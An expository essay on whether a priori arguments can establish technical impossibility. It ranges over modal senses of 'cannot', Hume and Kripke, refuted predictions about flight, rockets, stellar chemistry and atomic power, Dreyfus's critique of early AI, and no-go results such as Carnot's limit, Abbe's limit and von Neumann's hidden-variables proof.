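# Can a priori arguments show what technologies and minds can do?

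## What does it mean to argue from principles that something is impossible?

An a priori argument has premises that people can supposedly know without observation or experiment. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have used such arguments to conclude that some machine could never exist, and many writers have used them to conclude that artificial intelligence will always lack some ability that people have. The premises come from the meanings of words, from theorems, or from general views about matter and mind. A few of these arguments are as certain as anything people know, but others convinced able people until somebody built the machine that was supposed to be impossible.

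René Descartes claimed in 1637 that no machine could ever hold a conversation. *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, quotes the passage. Descartes allowed that someone might build a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out when touched, but held that it could never vary its phrases to answer the sense of what people said to it. Several people could say that a machine cannot do this and agree about very little else, because "cannot" has more than one meaning.

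### Three senses of "cannot"

Someone who calls a thing impossible may mean that the idea of it contradicts itself. They might argue, for example, that a conversing machine is like a married bachelor, because a machine only carries out instructions that someone fixed in advance, while a conversation is a free exchange. They are denying that such a machine is *logically possible*. Something is logically possible if a person could describe it without contradiction; an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as consistency with the laws of logic.

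Someone else may grant that the description makes sense but deny that the thing is *physically possible*, meaning that the laws of nature allow it. They might think that sensible speech depends on something in living tissue that no other arrangement of matter can supply. Another speaker may accept that the thing is logically and physically possible but doubt that anybody will ever assemble enough gears, or write enough rules, to do the job. This speaker denies its *feasibility*, meaning that someone could build it with obtainable knowledge, materials, time and money.

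A starship that travels faster than light is logically possible, since novelists describe such ships without contradicting themselves, but it is physically impossible. A one-hour journey from London to New York is possible in both senses, since a satellite in low orbit covers that distance in less than a quarter of an hour, but no airline can offer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) includes both limits in a list of ten everyday uses of "cannot", and the reason it gives for the second is that "Planes that fast haven't been built yet". A design that contradicts itself can never be built. Showing that a design would cost too much rules it out only for now, because feasibility can change over time, and concluding that it will never be feasible requires some further reason.

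People easily shift between these senses because each use can be true on its own. In the encyclopedia's example, Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra agrees, then tells him he couldn't have left, since he had promised to meet her. Both are right. In arguments about machines, it is tempting to shift from infeasibility to a stronger kind of impossibility. A writer lists the shortcomings of present equipment and then concludes as if they had found a contradiction.

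"Possible" can also describe what people know. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (10, for instance, is 3 + 7). Kripke (1980) points out in *Naming and Necessity* that the conjecture, whether true or false, could not have been otherwise, because calculation settles whether any given number is such a sum. Nobody had a proof either way at the time, so as far as anyone knew, it could turn out to be true or false. Someone who calls a conversing machine "possible" may likewise mean only that nobody has ruled it out.

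### What reasoning alone can settle

Knowledge is *empirical* when it rests on observation or experiment. We can work out that three times five is half of thirty without observing anything, but we need observation to know that water drowns people. Kripke adds two cautions about the a priori that people often forget. First, the term describes a way of knowing something, and the same truth may be knowable in more than one way. Somebody who calculates that a large number is prime knows it a priori, but a person who learns it from a computer believes it on empirical grounds, because that belief rests on the laws of physics and on how the machine is built. Second, a priori knowledge is not always certain, since both writers and readers of proofs overlook mistakes.

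Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that nobody can demonstrate a matter of fact. He divided everything people can inquire into between relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry and arithmetic, and matters of fact. To demonstrate something is to show that its denial contains a contradiction, but a person can deny any matter of fact without contradiction, even when the denial is false. For example, the claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is as intelligible as the claim that it will.

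Hume then applied the rule to causes, which is how it bears on machines. An effect is a different event from its cause, so nobody can discover the effect by studying the cause alone. Adam, with perfect reason and no experience, could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Someone who had never seen a collision could watch one billiard ball roll towards another and imagine a hundred outcomes, but would have no reason to prefer any of them. "If we reason a priori, anything may appear able to produce anything," Hume wrote; for all we can tell by reason alone, a falling pebble might put out the sun. Millican (2007), introducing the *Enquiry*, draws the lesson that science must proceed by experiment and systematic observation, and sees the successes of relativity theory as part of its vindication.

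Hume remarked that a voice talking sensibly in the dark assures us that a person is there, because such talk comes from the way humans are made. He offered this as an inference from experience, and in 1748 it was a good one, since every sensible voice anyone had heard belonged to a person. The inference is weaker now that machines can talk, but it was never a proof. By Hume's own rule, nobody could have demonstrated either that only a person can produce such a voice or that something else can.

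Rationalists, who give reason a larger share in knowledge than Hume did, can point to mathematics, and here Hume agreed with them. With mathematics alone a person can rule out some machines for good. Take a machine that prints the largest prime number. Suppose it prints *p*. Multiply together all the primes up to *p* and add 1:

*N* = 2 × 3 × 5 × … × *p* + 1

Dividing *N* by any prime up to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, so *N* has one larger than *p*, and *p* is not the largest prime. If the machine prints 13, for example, *N* is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Better materials, longer running times and cleverer programmers would make no difference. The proof relies on very few facts about the world, because the machine is described as printing the largest prime, and no largest prime exists.

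Kripke complicates the other half of Hume's scheme, the maxim that whatever the mind clearly conceives is possible. Millican (2024), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, calls this maxim the Conceivability Principle. Kripke's example is water. People picked it out by its look, feel and taste long before chemists discovered that it is H2O, and they used the word for that stuff, whatever it might turn out to be. Suppose another liquid had filled the lakes, one that looked and tasted the same but had a different molecular structure. Kripke holds that this liquid would have been "fool's water" and not water, just as iron pyrites is fool's gold and not gold. Given that water is H2O, then, it could not have been anything else. This truth is necessary, in the sense that philosophers call metaphysical, but nobody could have discovered it without chemistry.

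A person can imagine discovering that water is not H2O, even though water could not be anything else. Hilary Putnam wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Nathan Salmon quotes: "It is conceivable but it isn't possible!" Similarly, an inventor may find no contradiction in describing an engine that runs on water containing no hydrogen, but the engine is still impossible. Some arguments about machine minds start from a case that their author finds imaginable, which does not show that the case is possible.

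Philosophers still dispute what the water example shows. Soames (2006) argues in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori* that it led to an important advance, which was to distinguish what could have been true from what reasoning alone cannot rule out. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, recognise only one range of possibilities and explain such cases by two readings of the same sentence. On the first reading, "water" names whatever liquid the lakes turn out to hold, so "water is H2O" is false if they hold something else. On the second, if the lakes actually hold H2O, "water" names H2O in every imagined case. On both accounts, we need chemistry to learn that water is H2O.

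Some philosophers think that the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary too. On this view, a world whose bodies broke the law of gravitation would contain no mass, only something similar that the encyclopedia calls "schmass". Others think that the laws could have been different. The disagreement makes little difference to a builder, who has to work with the actual laws and can learn them only from experience.

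### From a proof to a machine

An argument from principle about a real machine usually has this form:

1. Nothing that satisfies certain assumptions can have a certain property.
2. This real system satisfies those assumptions.
3. So this real system cannot have that property.

The reasoning behind line 1 is an *impossibility proof*, which a person can check without doing any experiments. Line 2 is the *bridging premise*, and it needs its own evidence, usually about how the system works. Hume drew the same distinction in mechanics. In his terms, the force of a moving body is proportional to its quantity of matter times its velocity, so a small body can shift a great weight if a machine makes it move fast enough. Geometry gives the right dimensions for the machine's parts. But Hume held that people discovered the law itself by experience, and that no amount of abstract reasoning would have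 brought them closer to it.

A sound deduction can fail to settle the question it was meant to answer. For example, suppose a machine's reply depends only on the last sentence it received, so that it answers a sentence *s* with *f*(*s*), where *f* is any fixed rule. A speaker asks "Why?" twice in one evening, once on hearing that the train is late and once on hearing that the soup is cold. The two questions call for different answers, but the machine receives the same *s* both times, so it gives the same *f*(*s*) and at least one of its answers is wrong. Therefore no machine of this kind can hold a conversation, however large or ingenious the rule *f* is.

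To apply this deduction to computers, someone adds the premise that a computer is a machine of this kind, since a program that makes no random choices always gives the same output for the same input. But the "input" need not be only the latest sentence. A computer with a memory can keep the earlier sentences, so its reply can depend on the whole exchange, *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), and the second "Why?" can get a different answer from the first. Chat programs work this way. They use a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which generates text piece by piece, and they give the model the earlier conversation along with each new message. The deduction is still valid, but it doesn't apply to these machines, so it leaves open whether a computer can converse.

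A critic might save the bridging premise by defining a "machine" as a device with no memory of earlier sentences. Hume gave an example of this move. He observed that the claim that there can be no injustice where there is no property is only a definition, though it looks like reasoning, because the speaker defines injustice as a violation of property. The critic's conclusion about machines would likewise be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about actual computers.

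### One success against many failures

Building one machine that holds a conversation shows that such a machine is logically possible, physically possible and feasible, even if the builder does not understand why it works. Failed attempts cannot show the opposite, because each concerns only one design and there are always designs that nobody has tried. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difference. If a computer checked these numbers in order, a single counterexample would refute the conjecture, but even after a century without one, the next number could be an exception unless someone had found a proof.

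Repeated failure is some evidence of impossibility. Hume believed that no chain of reasoning justifies the step from past experience to expectations about the future, and his first evidence was that he could not find one. He admitted that this was weak, and that it would be "unpardonable arrogance" to conclude that an argument does not exist because he had missed it. He thought the case would become convincing in time if many able philosophers searched and found nothing. He also tried a stronger argument, dividing all reasoning into two kinds and arguing that neither could supply the missing step. A record of failure becomes an impossibility proof when someone finds a consideration like this, which covers all the untried cases together. Engineers reject the faster-than-light ship on similar grounds, relying on a theory that has passed its tests elsewhere and applies to every ship.

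A success refutes a claim of impossibility only if it achieves the thing the claim ruled out. Descartes's test was whether a machine could vary its phrases to respond to the meaning of what people say, and language models now do that every day. Someone who still holds that no machine converses must mean something more by "converse", perhaps that the speaker understands, and a transcript alone may not settle whether a machine does.

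A working machine would refute the claim that such a machine is impossible, but until someone builds one, the claim has to be judged some other way. A person who sees no way to build it may have found a real contradiction or may only have run out of ideas, and the conviction can feel the same in both cases. Dennett describes the difficulty as telling "genuine a priori proofs of impossibility from mere failures of imagination".

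## How have confident claims of technical impossibility turned out?

The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected expert claims of impossibility that turned out to be false, and in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he sorted them into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the experts have the facts that show the thing can be done but do not draw that conclusion. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason well from what is known at the time but do not allow for a decisive fact discovered later. A careful reader could have caught a failure of nerve when the claim was published, but with a failure of imagination could only have noticed that the argument assumed all the relevant facts were known.

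### Mistakes that a reader could have caught

Simon Newcomb (1906), a leading American astronomer, argued in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that people could not build a heavier-than-air machine to carry them over long distances. He wrote the essay in 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine failed a trial. He began with the opposing argument that people will fly because birds do, and people know far more about nature than birds do. He replied that a bird is a complete machine, while an aircraft has to carry a pilot, who adds about 150 pounds of dead weight.

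His main argument was about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. For a machine of length *L*,

weight = *aL*³ and lift = *bL*², so lift ÷ weight = *b* ÷ (*aL*)

where *a* and *b* stay the same as long as the design does. A toy that can lift five times its own weight would therefore barely lift itself if someone made it five times as long. Newcomb saw the same limit in animals. Insects are the most numerous fliers, and the series stops at the condor, which weighs much less than a man.

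The algebra is correct, but it applies only to machines built on the same model, as Newcomb said. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the model, in effect by joining many small machines together. Newcomb called this "quite true" and asked how anyone would apply the combined forces. The algebra also leaves out speed. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine of twice the size can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew speed mattered, since he wrote in the same essay that a plane ten feet square could bear a man at a few hundred feet a second. Glider pilots had already landed many times by 1903, but Newcomb could not see how the pilot of such a plane would land, because a machine that slowed down would start to fall.

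The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, and in October 1905 Wilbur Wright covered 24 miles in one flight, so Newcomb's essay was already wrong when the book came out. The essay does not contain the words "utterly impossible", which a popular quotation attributes to him. He claimed to have ruled out such flight with any combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". He allowed that a new discovery might make it possible, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel. The Wrights needed no new discovery, because they used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote. He had considered only steam and electricity as sources of power.

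Alexander Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor, argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the Moon. His words circulate mainly through later retellings, but anyone can check the arithmetic. To escape the Earth's gravity, a body needs a speed of about 7 miles a second, which is 11,265 metres a second. At that speed its energy of motion is

½*v*² = ½ × 11,265² joules per kilogram ≈ 63,500 joules per gram ≈ 15,200 calories per gram

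Bickerton calculated that a projectile needs 15,180 calories per gram to escape Earth's gravity. He put the energy of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, at less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that even an explosive carrying nothing else would have only a tenth of the energy it needed.

Both figures are about right, but the explosive does not have to escape. A rocket burns its fuel on the way up and leaves the exhaust behind, so a large mass of fuel can give its energy to a small cargo. Some of that energy goes into the exhaust, and the exact requirement follows from the rocket equation. If the exhaust leaves at speed *u* and the rocket has to reach speed *v*, then

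starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(*v*/*u*)

With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a rocket must have about 42 times as much mass fuelled as empty to escape Earth, ignoring air resistance and the time spent climbing against gravity. This makes a Moon rocket large and expensive, but not impossible.

Seven years before Bickerton's 1926 argument, Goddard (1919) correctly calculated in *Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* that an efficient rocket consisting mostly of propellant could send a small mass beyond the Earth's attraction. According to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, a 1920 *New York Times* editorial denied that a rocket could work in a vacuum. Experiments contradicted the editorial. A reply to such critics in Scientific American reported that a rocket's thrust was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. In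 March 1926, Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which flew for 2.5 seconds and rose 12.5 metres.

In an interview for Daniel's article *By Rocket to the Moon*, the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie ruled out firing a projectile from a gun, but said that a rocket keeps gaining speed because its mass falls as it burns fuel. Even so, *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column of 1935, repeated the figure of 15,000 calories and said that experts knew of no suitable propellant. A Soviet rocket sent a probe to the Moon's surface in 1959.

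### Facts that were still missing

Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), argued that nobody would ever learn what the stars consist of. The French philosopher's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Sight is the only one of our senses that reaches the stars.
2. So we can learn about the stars only what we can reduce to visual observation.
3. Visual observation of the stars consists in measuring angles and counting time, which yields only their shapes, distances, sizes and motions.
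4. So we can never learn their chemical composition.

Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen refuted the third premise in 1859, two years after Comte's death. Each element, as a hot vapour, gives off light in its own set of colours. A cooler vapour of the same element absorbs those colours from light that passes through it. When a prism spreads out sunlight, thin dark lines appear at certain colours, and Kirchhoff matched two of them to sodium. He inferred that the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium, and astronomers soon applied the method to other stars. The discovery did not refute Comte's first two premises, because an observer reads the lines by sight, but it showed that he had underestimated what sight could reveal. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of the dark lines about twenty years before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew what they meant.

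UNLV's *Auguste Comte portrait* reproduces a short English version of the passage, now in circulation, in which Comte calls such knowledge "inconceivable". The original French is just as firm: we could never study the composition of the stars "par aucun moyen", by any means. The short version also omits his warnings. Comte wrote that it would be rash to fix the limits of knowledge precisely, and that people judge these limits by how much they happen to know. Someone ignorant of mathematics, for instance, cannot understand how anyone could measure the distance to a planet. He advised suspending judgement when it was unclear whether visual observation could answer a question, and lamented that few people do. He had no proof that chemistry required anything besides sight, so he should have suspended judgement about the composition of the stars.

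Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in September 1933. The familiar wording comes from a summary in *Nature*, quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011): for people who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations, "such expectations are the merest moonshine". According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood better than anyone how much energy the atom held, and he feared that someone might release it before people had learned to live in peace. But *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, already described him as doubting that anyone could harness it.

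Backreaction defends the remark as reasonable in context, because Rutherford was talking about reactions triggered by a proton beam from an accelerator. Most of the protons miss. If each proton carries 500,000 electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy used for single particles), and one in a hundred million splits a nucleus and releases 17 million, the average energy released is 0.17 electronvolts per proton. A better accelerator might improve the odds somewhat, but they would have to be about three million times better for the reactions to release as much energy as the protons carry.

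The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way to do without the beam. He would use neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If one neutron caused a reaction that released two more, and each of those caused another reaction, the number of reactions would double at every step. After eighty steps it would exceed 10²⁴, with no further energy from outside. Nobody knew of an element that would behave this way until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Rutherford's calculation was sound for reactions that each need a proton from an accelerator, but he had extended his conclusion to atomic power in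 general.

### What the list leaves out

Clarke's first law, a rule of thumb he drew from such cases, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible and very probably wrong when he says that something is impossible. His second law is that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible.

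The first law is a claim about how often experts are wrong, which a collection of refuted claims cannot support. If experts made a thousand claims of impossibility and 950 were correct, the other fifty would fill a book. If only 500 were correct, the book could look the same. The error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of all claims, and the book gives only some of the wrong ones.

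The correct claims are hard to collect because no memorable event confirms them. The failure to build a perpetual motion machine, for example, has no date comparable to that of the Wrights' first flight. Newcomb's essay contains a correct claim that hardly anyone quotes. He called proposals for a balloon made of a thin, hollow shell with the air pumped out futile because no known substance would withstand the pressure, and no such balloon has gone into service since. Comte, in the same lesson as his mistake about the stars, correctly predicted that astronomers would soon measure the distances to some of them, and Friedrich Bessel did so in 1838.

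A fair test would start from a list of claims drawn up before the outcomes were known, with the conditions attached to each. The count of failed claims would still be only a minimum, since a claim that stands today may fall later. The test would also have to separate kinds of claim. Isaac Asimov suggested one such division in 1977, when he wrote that if the public rallies with great fervour behind an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

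Some limits can be discovered without trying to cross them, though Clarke's second law is still good advice for inventors. For example, we know from a proof that no machine can print the largest prime number, because there isn't one. The arguments of Comte, Newcomb, Bickerton and Rutherford were not proofs of that kind. Each contained some sound reasoning but relied on a false bridging premise about what an observer, an aircraft, a rocket or a reactor would have to be like. Readers can check new arguments for such a premise, however often arguments of this type turn out to be wrong.

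### Dreyfus and the forecasts of 1957

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music of considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the programs researchers had built.

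Dreyfus, a philosopher, was largely right about those programs. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had announced a chess program, and other writers then claimed that machines already played a good game. The program lost its last official match, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. The theorem was an elementary result about isosceles triangles, and Dreyfus found that historians attributed the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right word.

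Dreyfus also found a pattern of early success on simple tasks followed by slow progress on harder ones. In 1960 the designer of the geometry program wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957 another researcher expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Neither prediction came true on time. Forecasts with deadlines are easier to score than claims of impossibility, because a missed deadline is as easy to see as a met one. But he chose these examples too, so they can't be used to estimate how often the optimists were wrong either.

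Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, but he did not say that a computer could never play well. Chess is finite, so a machine could in principle work through every line of play, and he called the objection to this "only a practical objection". The number of lines grows so fast that a real program has to ignore most of them and may miss the winning one. Human players seemed to manage differently. One player, whose spoken commentary Simon had published, first noticed that a rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player had taken in the whole board at the edge of attention, rather than checking the pieces one by one, and that no program could copy this.

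Dreyfus was more pessimistic about programs that used rules of thumb to judge a position. He argued that to define "danger" in chess, for example, a programmer has to mention forced mates and the threat of losing pieces, and that defining those precisely means mentioning danger again. He concluded that the definitions in a sufficiently refined program of this kind would become circular, and that its limits would then be "a matter of principle". In 1967 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat Dreyfus. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's forecast by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them with rough measures, so it didn't need a precise definition of danger.

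Dreyfus also accused the optimists of arguing a priori. He took as his example an argument by Edward Feigenbaum, another early researcher:

1. Human thinking is information processing in the nervous system.
2. These processes are "perfectly explicable".
3. A digital computer can carry out any process that someone has explained in this way.
4. So a digital computer can carry out all human thinking.

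Dreyfus accepted the third premise for information that someone has expressed completely and unambiguously. He objected that Feigenbaum gave no argument for the second, which requires thought to consist of separate, definite steps. The best evidence came from Newell and Simon, who compared a person's commentary on a logic problem with the steps of their program and acknowledged five discrepancies. They suggested that the person might have unconsciously taken the program's steps that the commentary didn't mention. Dreyfus thought this reasonable as a working hypothesis. But researchers then cited the programs as evidence for the hypothesis, although they had used it to explain away cases where the programs did not fit.

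Feigenbaum and his co-editor Julian Feldman had written that no evidence, argument or theorem showed that machines could not reach human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as the boast of a fifteenth-century alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone. The alchemist could truthfully say that nobody had proved his search hopeless, but that gave him no reason to expect his methods to succeed.

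Yet Dreyfus then made his own argument from principle. He asked readers to imagine a machine that bets on horses. It can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No one can list every fact that might matter. If the machine examines them all, it never finishes, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus concluded that everyday activities such as using a natural language were "totally intractable" for digital computers, and cited Descartes as having reached a similar view.

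Digital computers now translate between languages, recognise distorted handwriting and hold conversations. Dreyfus's argument assumed that a program must receive the relevant facts as separate items and decide explicitly which to consider. A language model has no such list. Its training adjusts very many numerical settings until it predicts text well, and facts affect its output through those settings. Dreyfus had noticed that people usually learn these skills from examples rather than rules, but he expected that only a different sort of machine could do the same. His analogy with alchemy allowed for such a machine, since he wrote that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they gave up the alchemists' methods and started to work on the nucleus.

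## When does an impossibility proof settle what can be built?

Comte and Newcomb argued for their limits without stating all their assumptions. Other people have deduced limits from stated assumptions, and physicists call such results *no-go theorems*. If the deduction is correct, no later invention can refute it, yet people have sometimes achieved what a correct deduction seemed to rule out. Engineers still work within Sadi Carnot's limit on engines, and programmers within Alan Turing's limit on software. But biologists now routinely see detail finer than Ernst Abbe's limit on microscopes, and physicists have devised a theory that John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics seemed to rule out.

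### Heat engines

Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines. According to *Goedel and Physics*, an essay on limits in physics, these attempts fully died down only in the nineteenth century, when physicists worked out the consequences of the laws of thermodynamics. The crudest of these machines would create energy from nothing, contrary to the first law. A subtler one would power a ship without fuel by turning heat from the sea entirely into work. It would create no energy, but it would break the second law, one version of which is that no machine can keep turning heat from a source at a single temperature entirely into work.

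Carnot, a French engineer, found in 1824 that ordinary engines have a related limit. A heat engine takes heat *Qh* from a hot source at temperature *Th*, turns some of it into work *W*, and releases the rest, *Qc*, at a lower temperature *Tc*. Its efficiency is the share of the heat that becomes work:

efficiency = *W* ÷ *Qh* = 1 − *Qc* ÷ *Qh*

The limit follows from another version of the second law, which is that total entropy never decreases. A body at temperature *T* gains entropy *Q* ÷ *T* when it takes in heat *Q*, and loses the same amount when it gives that heat up. The engine finishes each cycle in the state in which it began, so only the entropy of the source and the surroundings changes. The surroundings must gain at least as much as the source loses:

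*Qc* ÷ *Tc* ≥ *Qh* ÷ *Th*, so *Qc* ÷ *Qh* ≥ *Tc* ÷ *Th*, so efficiency ≤ 1 − *Tc* ÷ *Th*

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 K and releases it at 300 K can have an efficiency of at most 1 − 300 ÷ 800, or 62.5%.

Suppose an inventor claims an efficiency of 70%. From 1,000 joules of heat, the engine would produce 700 joules of work and release 300 joules to the cold side. The inventor could use 625 joules of the work to run an ideal Carnot engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which would take 375 joules from the cold side and return 1,000 joules to the hot source. The hot source would be unchanged, the cold side would have lost 75 joules, and the inventor would have gained 75 joules of work, as with the ship that runs on the heat of the sea. The argument does not depend on how the engine works, so it applies to every design,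 including those nobody has tried.

Nobody can know the second law of thermodynamics by reasoning alone. Physicists accept it because engines, refrigerators and chemical reactions conform to it, and because attempts to break it, including thought experiments, have failed. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being who opens a door between two boxes of gas to let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, which would heat one box and cool the other without doing any work. *Goedel and Physics* dates the final refutation of this "demon" to 1961 and credits the thermodynamic theory of computation. The usual explanation is that the being must keep a record of the molecules, and erasing the record produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed.

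Carnot's limit applies only to machines that run on heat. Human muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, at a body temperature of 310 K. A heat engine that released its waste heat at that temperature would need a source at 413 K, or about 140 °C, to reach the same efficiency. Muscles don't need such a source because they get work from chemical reactions without first turning the energy into heat. Applying Carnot's formula to them would rely on the false bridging premise that muscles are heat engines.

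### Microscopes

Abbe, a German physicist who designed microscopes for Carl Zeiss, published his limit in 1873. When light passes through a specimen with fine, regular stripes, it spreads into several beams, and the angle between them widens as the stripes get closer together. A lens can form an image of the stripes only if it collects at least two of the beams. If the stripes are too fine, the second beam misses the lens and the image is a uniform blur. The smallest spacing that the microscope can show is

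*d* = *λ* ÷ (2NA)

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A good lens with a drop of oil between it and the specimen has an NA of about 1.4. With green light of 500 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), *d* is 500 ÷ 2.8, or about 179 nanometres, which is larger than most viruses. Electron microscopes show finer detail because electrons have a much shorter wavelength, but a living cell does not survive the vacuum and the beam.

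Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way round the limit in 1994, called stimulated emission depletion, or STED. Biologists often attach fluorescent molecules to the parts of a cell they want to see. In a STED microscope, one laser makes the molecules in a small spot ready to glow, and the spot is no smaller than Abbe's formula allows. A second laser beam, shaped like a ring, then forces the molecules around the edge of the spot to give up their energy at a wavelength that a filter blocks. Only the molecules near the centre still glow in the colour that the detector records. The microscope moves the two beams across the specimen and builds up the image point by point. Its resolution is approximately

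*d* = *λ* ÷ (2NA × √(1 + *I* ÷ *Is*))

where *I* is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam at its brightest and *Is* is the intensity that switches off about half the molecules. If *I* is 99 times *Is*, the square root is 10 and the limit of 179 nanometres falls to about 18. Hell shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2014.

Abbe was right about how sharply light can be focused, and both laser beams in a STED microscope obey his limit. But the limit restricts the detail a biologist can see only if all the molecules in the focused spot glow together, so that their light overlaps. Nobody had listed this as an assumption, because nobody knew how to switch off some of the molecules and leave their neighbours glowing.

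### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called *hidden variables*, that fix the result in advance. The probabilities would then reflect only people's ignorance, as they do for a gas when no one knows where each molecule is. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule this out. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), physicists generally took the proof as strong support for the Copenhagen interpretation, the view that nothing lies behind the probabilities.

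The crucial assumption concerns averages. If *R* and *S* are two measurable quantities, von Neumann assumed that

average of (*R* + *S*) = average of *R* + average of *S*

even when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together. A particle's spin shows how much follows from this. In suitable units, a magnet pointing in one direction always gives +1 or −1, and so does a magnet at right angles to it. A physicist can measure the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two with a third magnet, halfway between them, and this gives +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). For a large batch of particles that quantum mechanics describes, the averages do add up. If the particles all line up with the third magnet, for instance, the first two averages are about 0.71 each and the third is 1.41.

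Hidden variables would fix the result for each particle, so the average for particles with the same hidden variables would be that result. Von Neumann's assumption then requires two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to +1.41 or −1.41. Two such numbers can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so no hidden variables can satisfy the assumption.

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, rejected the assumption in 1935. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) quotes and discusses her argument. Hermann accepted that averages add up for any batch of particles that quantum mechanics describes. But hidden variables would divide the batch into smaller groups, and she saw no reason why the rule should hold within each group. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She argued that insisting on it anyway meant assuming that the groups have no distinguishing features,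 which is what he had set out to prove.

Few physicists noticed her objection. In 1952 David Bohm revived an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927 and worked out a theory with hidden variables. In it, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The theory gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Even so, two physicists wrote in 1963 that von Neumann had given an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of whether hidden variables exist.

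Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, explained what had gone wrong. To measure the sum of the two spin quantities, a physicist has to turn the magnet and do a different experiment, so there is no reason why the result for a single particle should be the sum of the other two. Only the averages over many particles have to add up. Bell gave a simple example in which they do, and in which a hidden number determines each particle's result. The number lies between −½ and ½, with all values equally likely. If the particle's spin points up and the magnet is tilted by an angle *θ* of up to 90 degrees, the result is +1 whenever the hidden number is greater than −½ cos *θ*. The proportion of +1 results then matches the quantum prediction at every such angle. At 60 degrees, for example, the threshold is −¼, so three quarters of the particles give +1.

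Scholars now dispute how much von Neumann claimed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he never declared hidden variables impossible and showed only that a theory containing them must abandon the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, in which an operator represents each measurable quantity. Dieks quotes him as writing that it would be an exaggeration to call this "the absolute end of causality". Following Jeffrey Bub, Dieks also says that von Neumann used the rule about averages to define "*R* + *S*" when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together, so the rule was not an assumption that could be false. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum through operators, so the rule is a further claim, which hidden variables need not satisfy.

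The evidence about von Neumann's intentions is mixed, since he also wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for a different account to be possible. Both sides agree, however, that his proof does not rule out theories like Bohm's.

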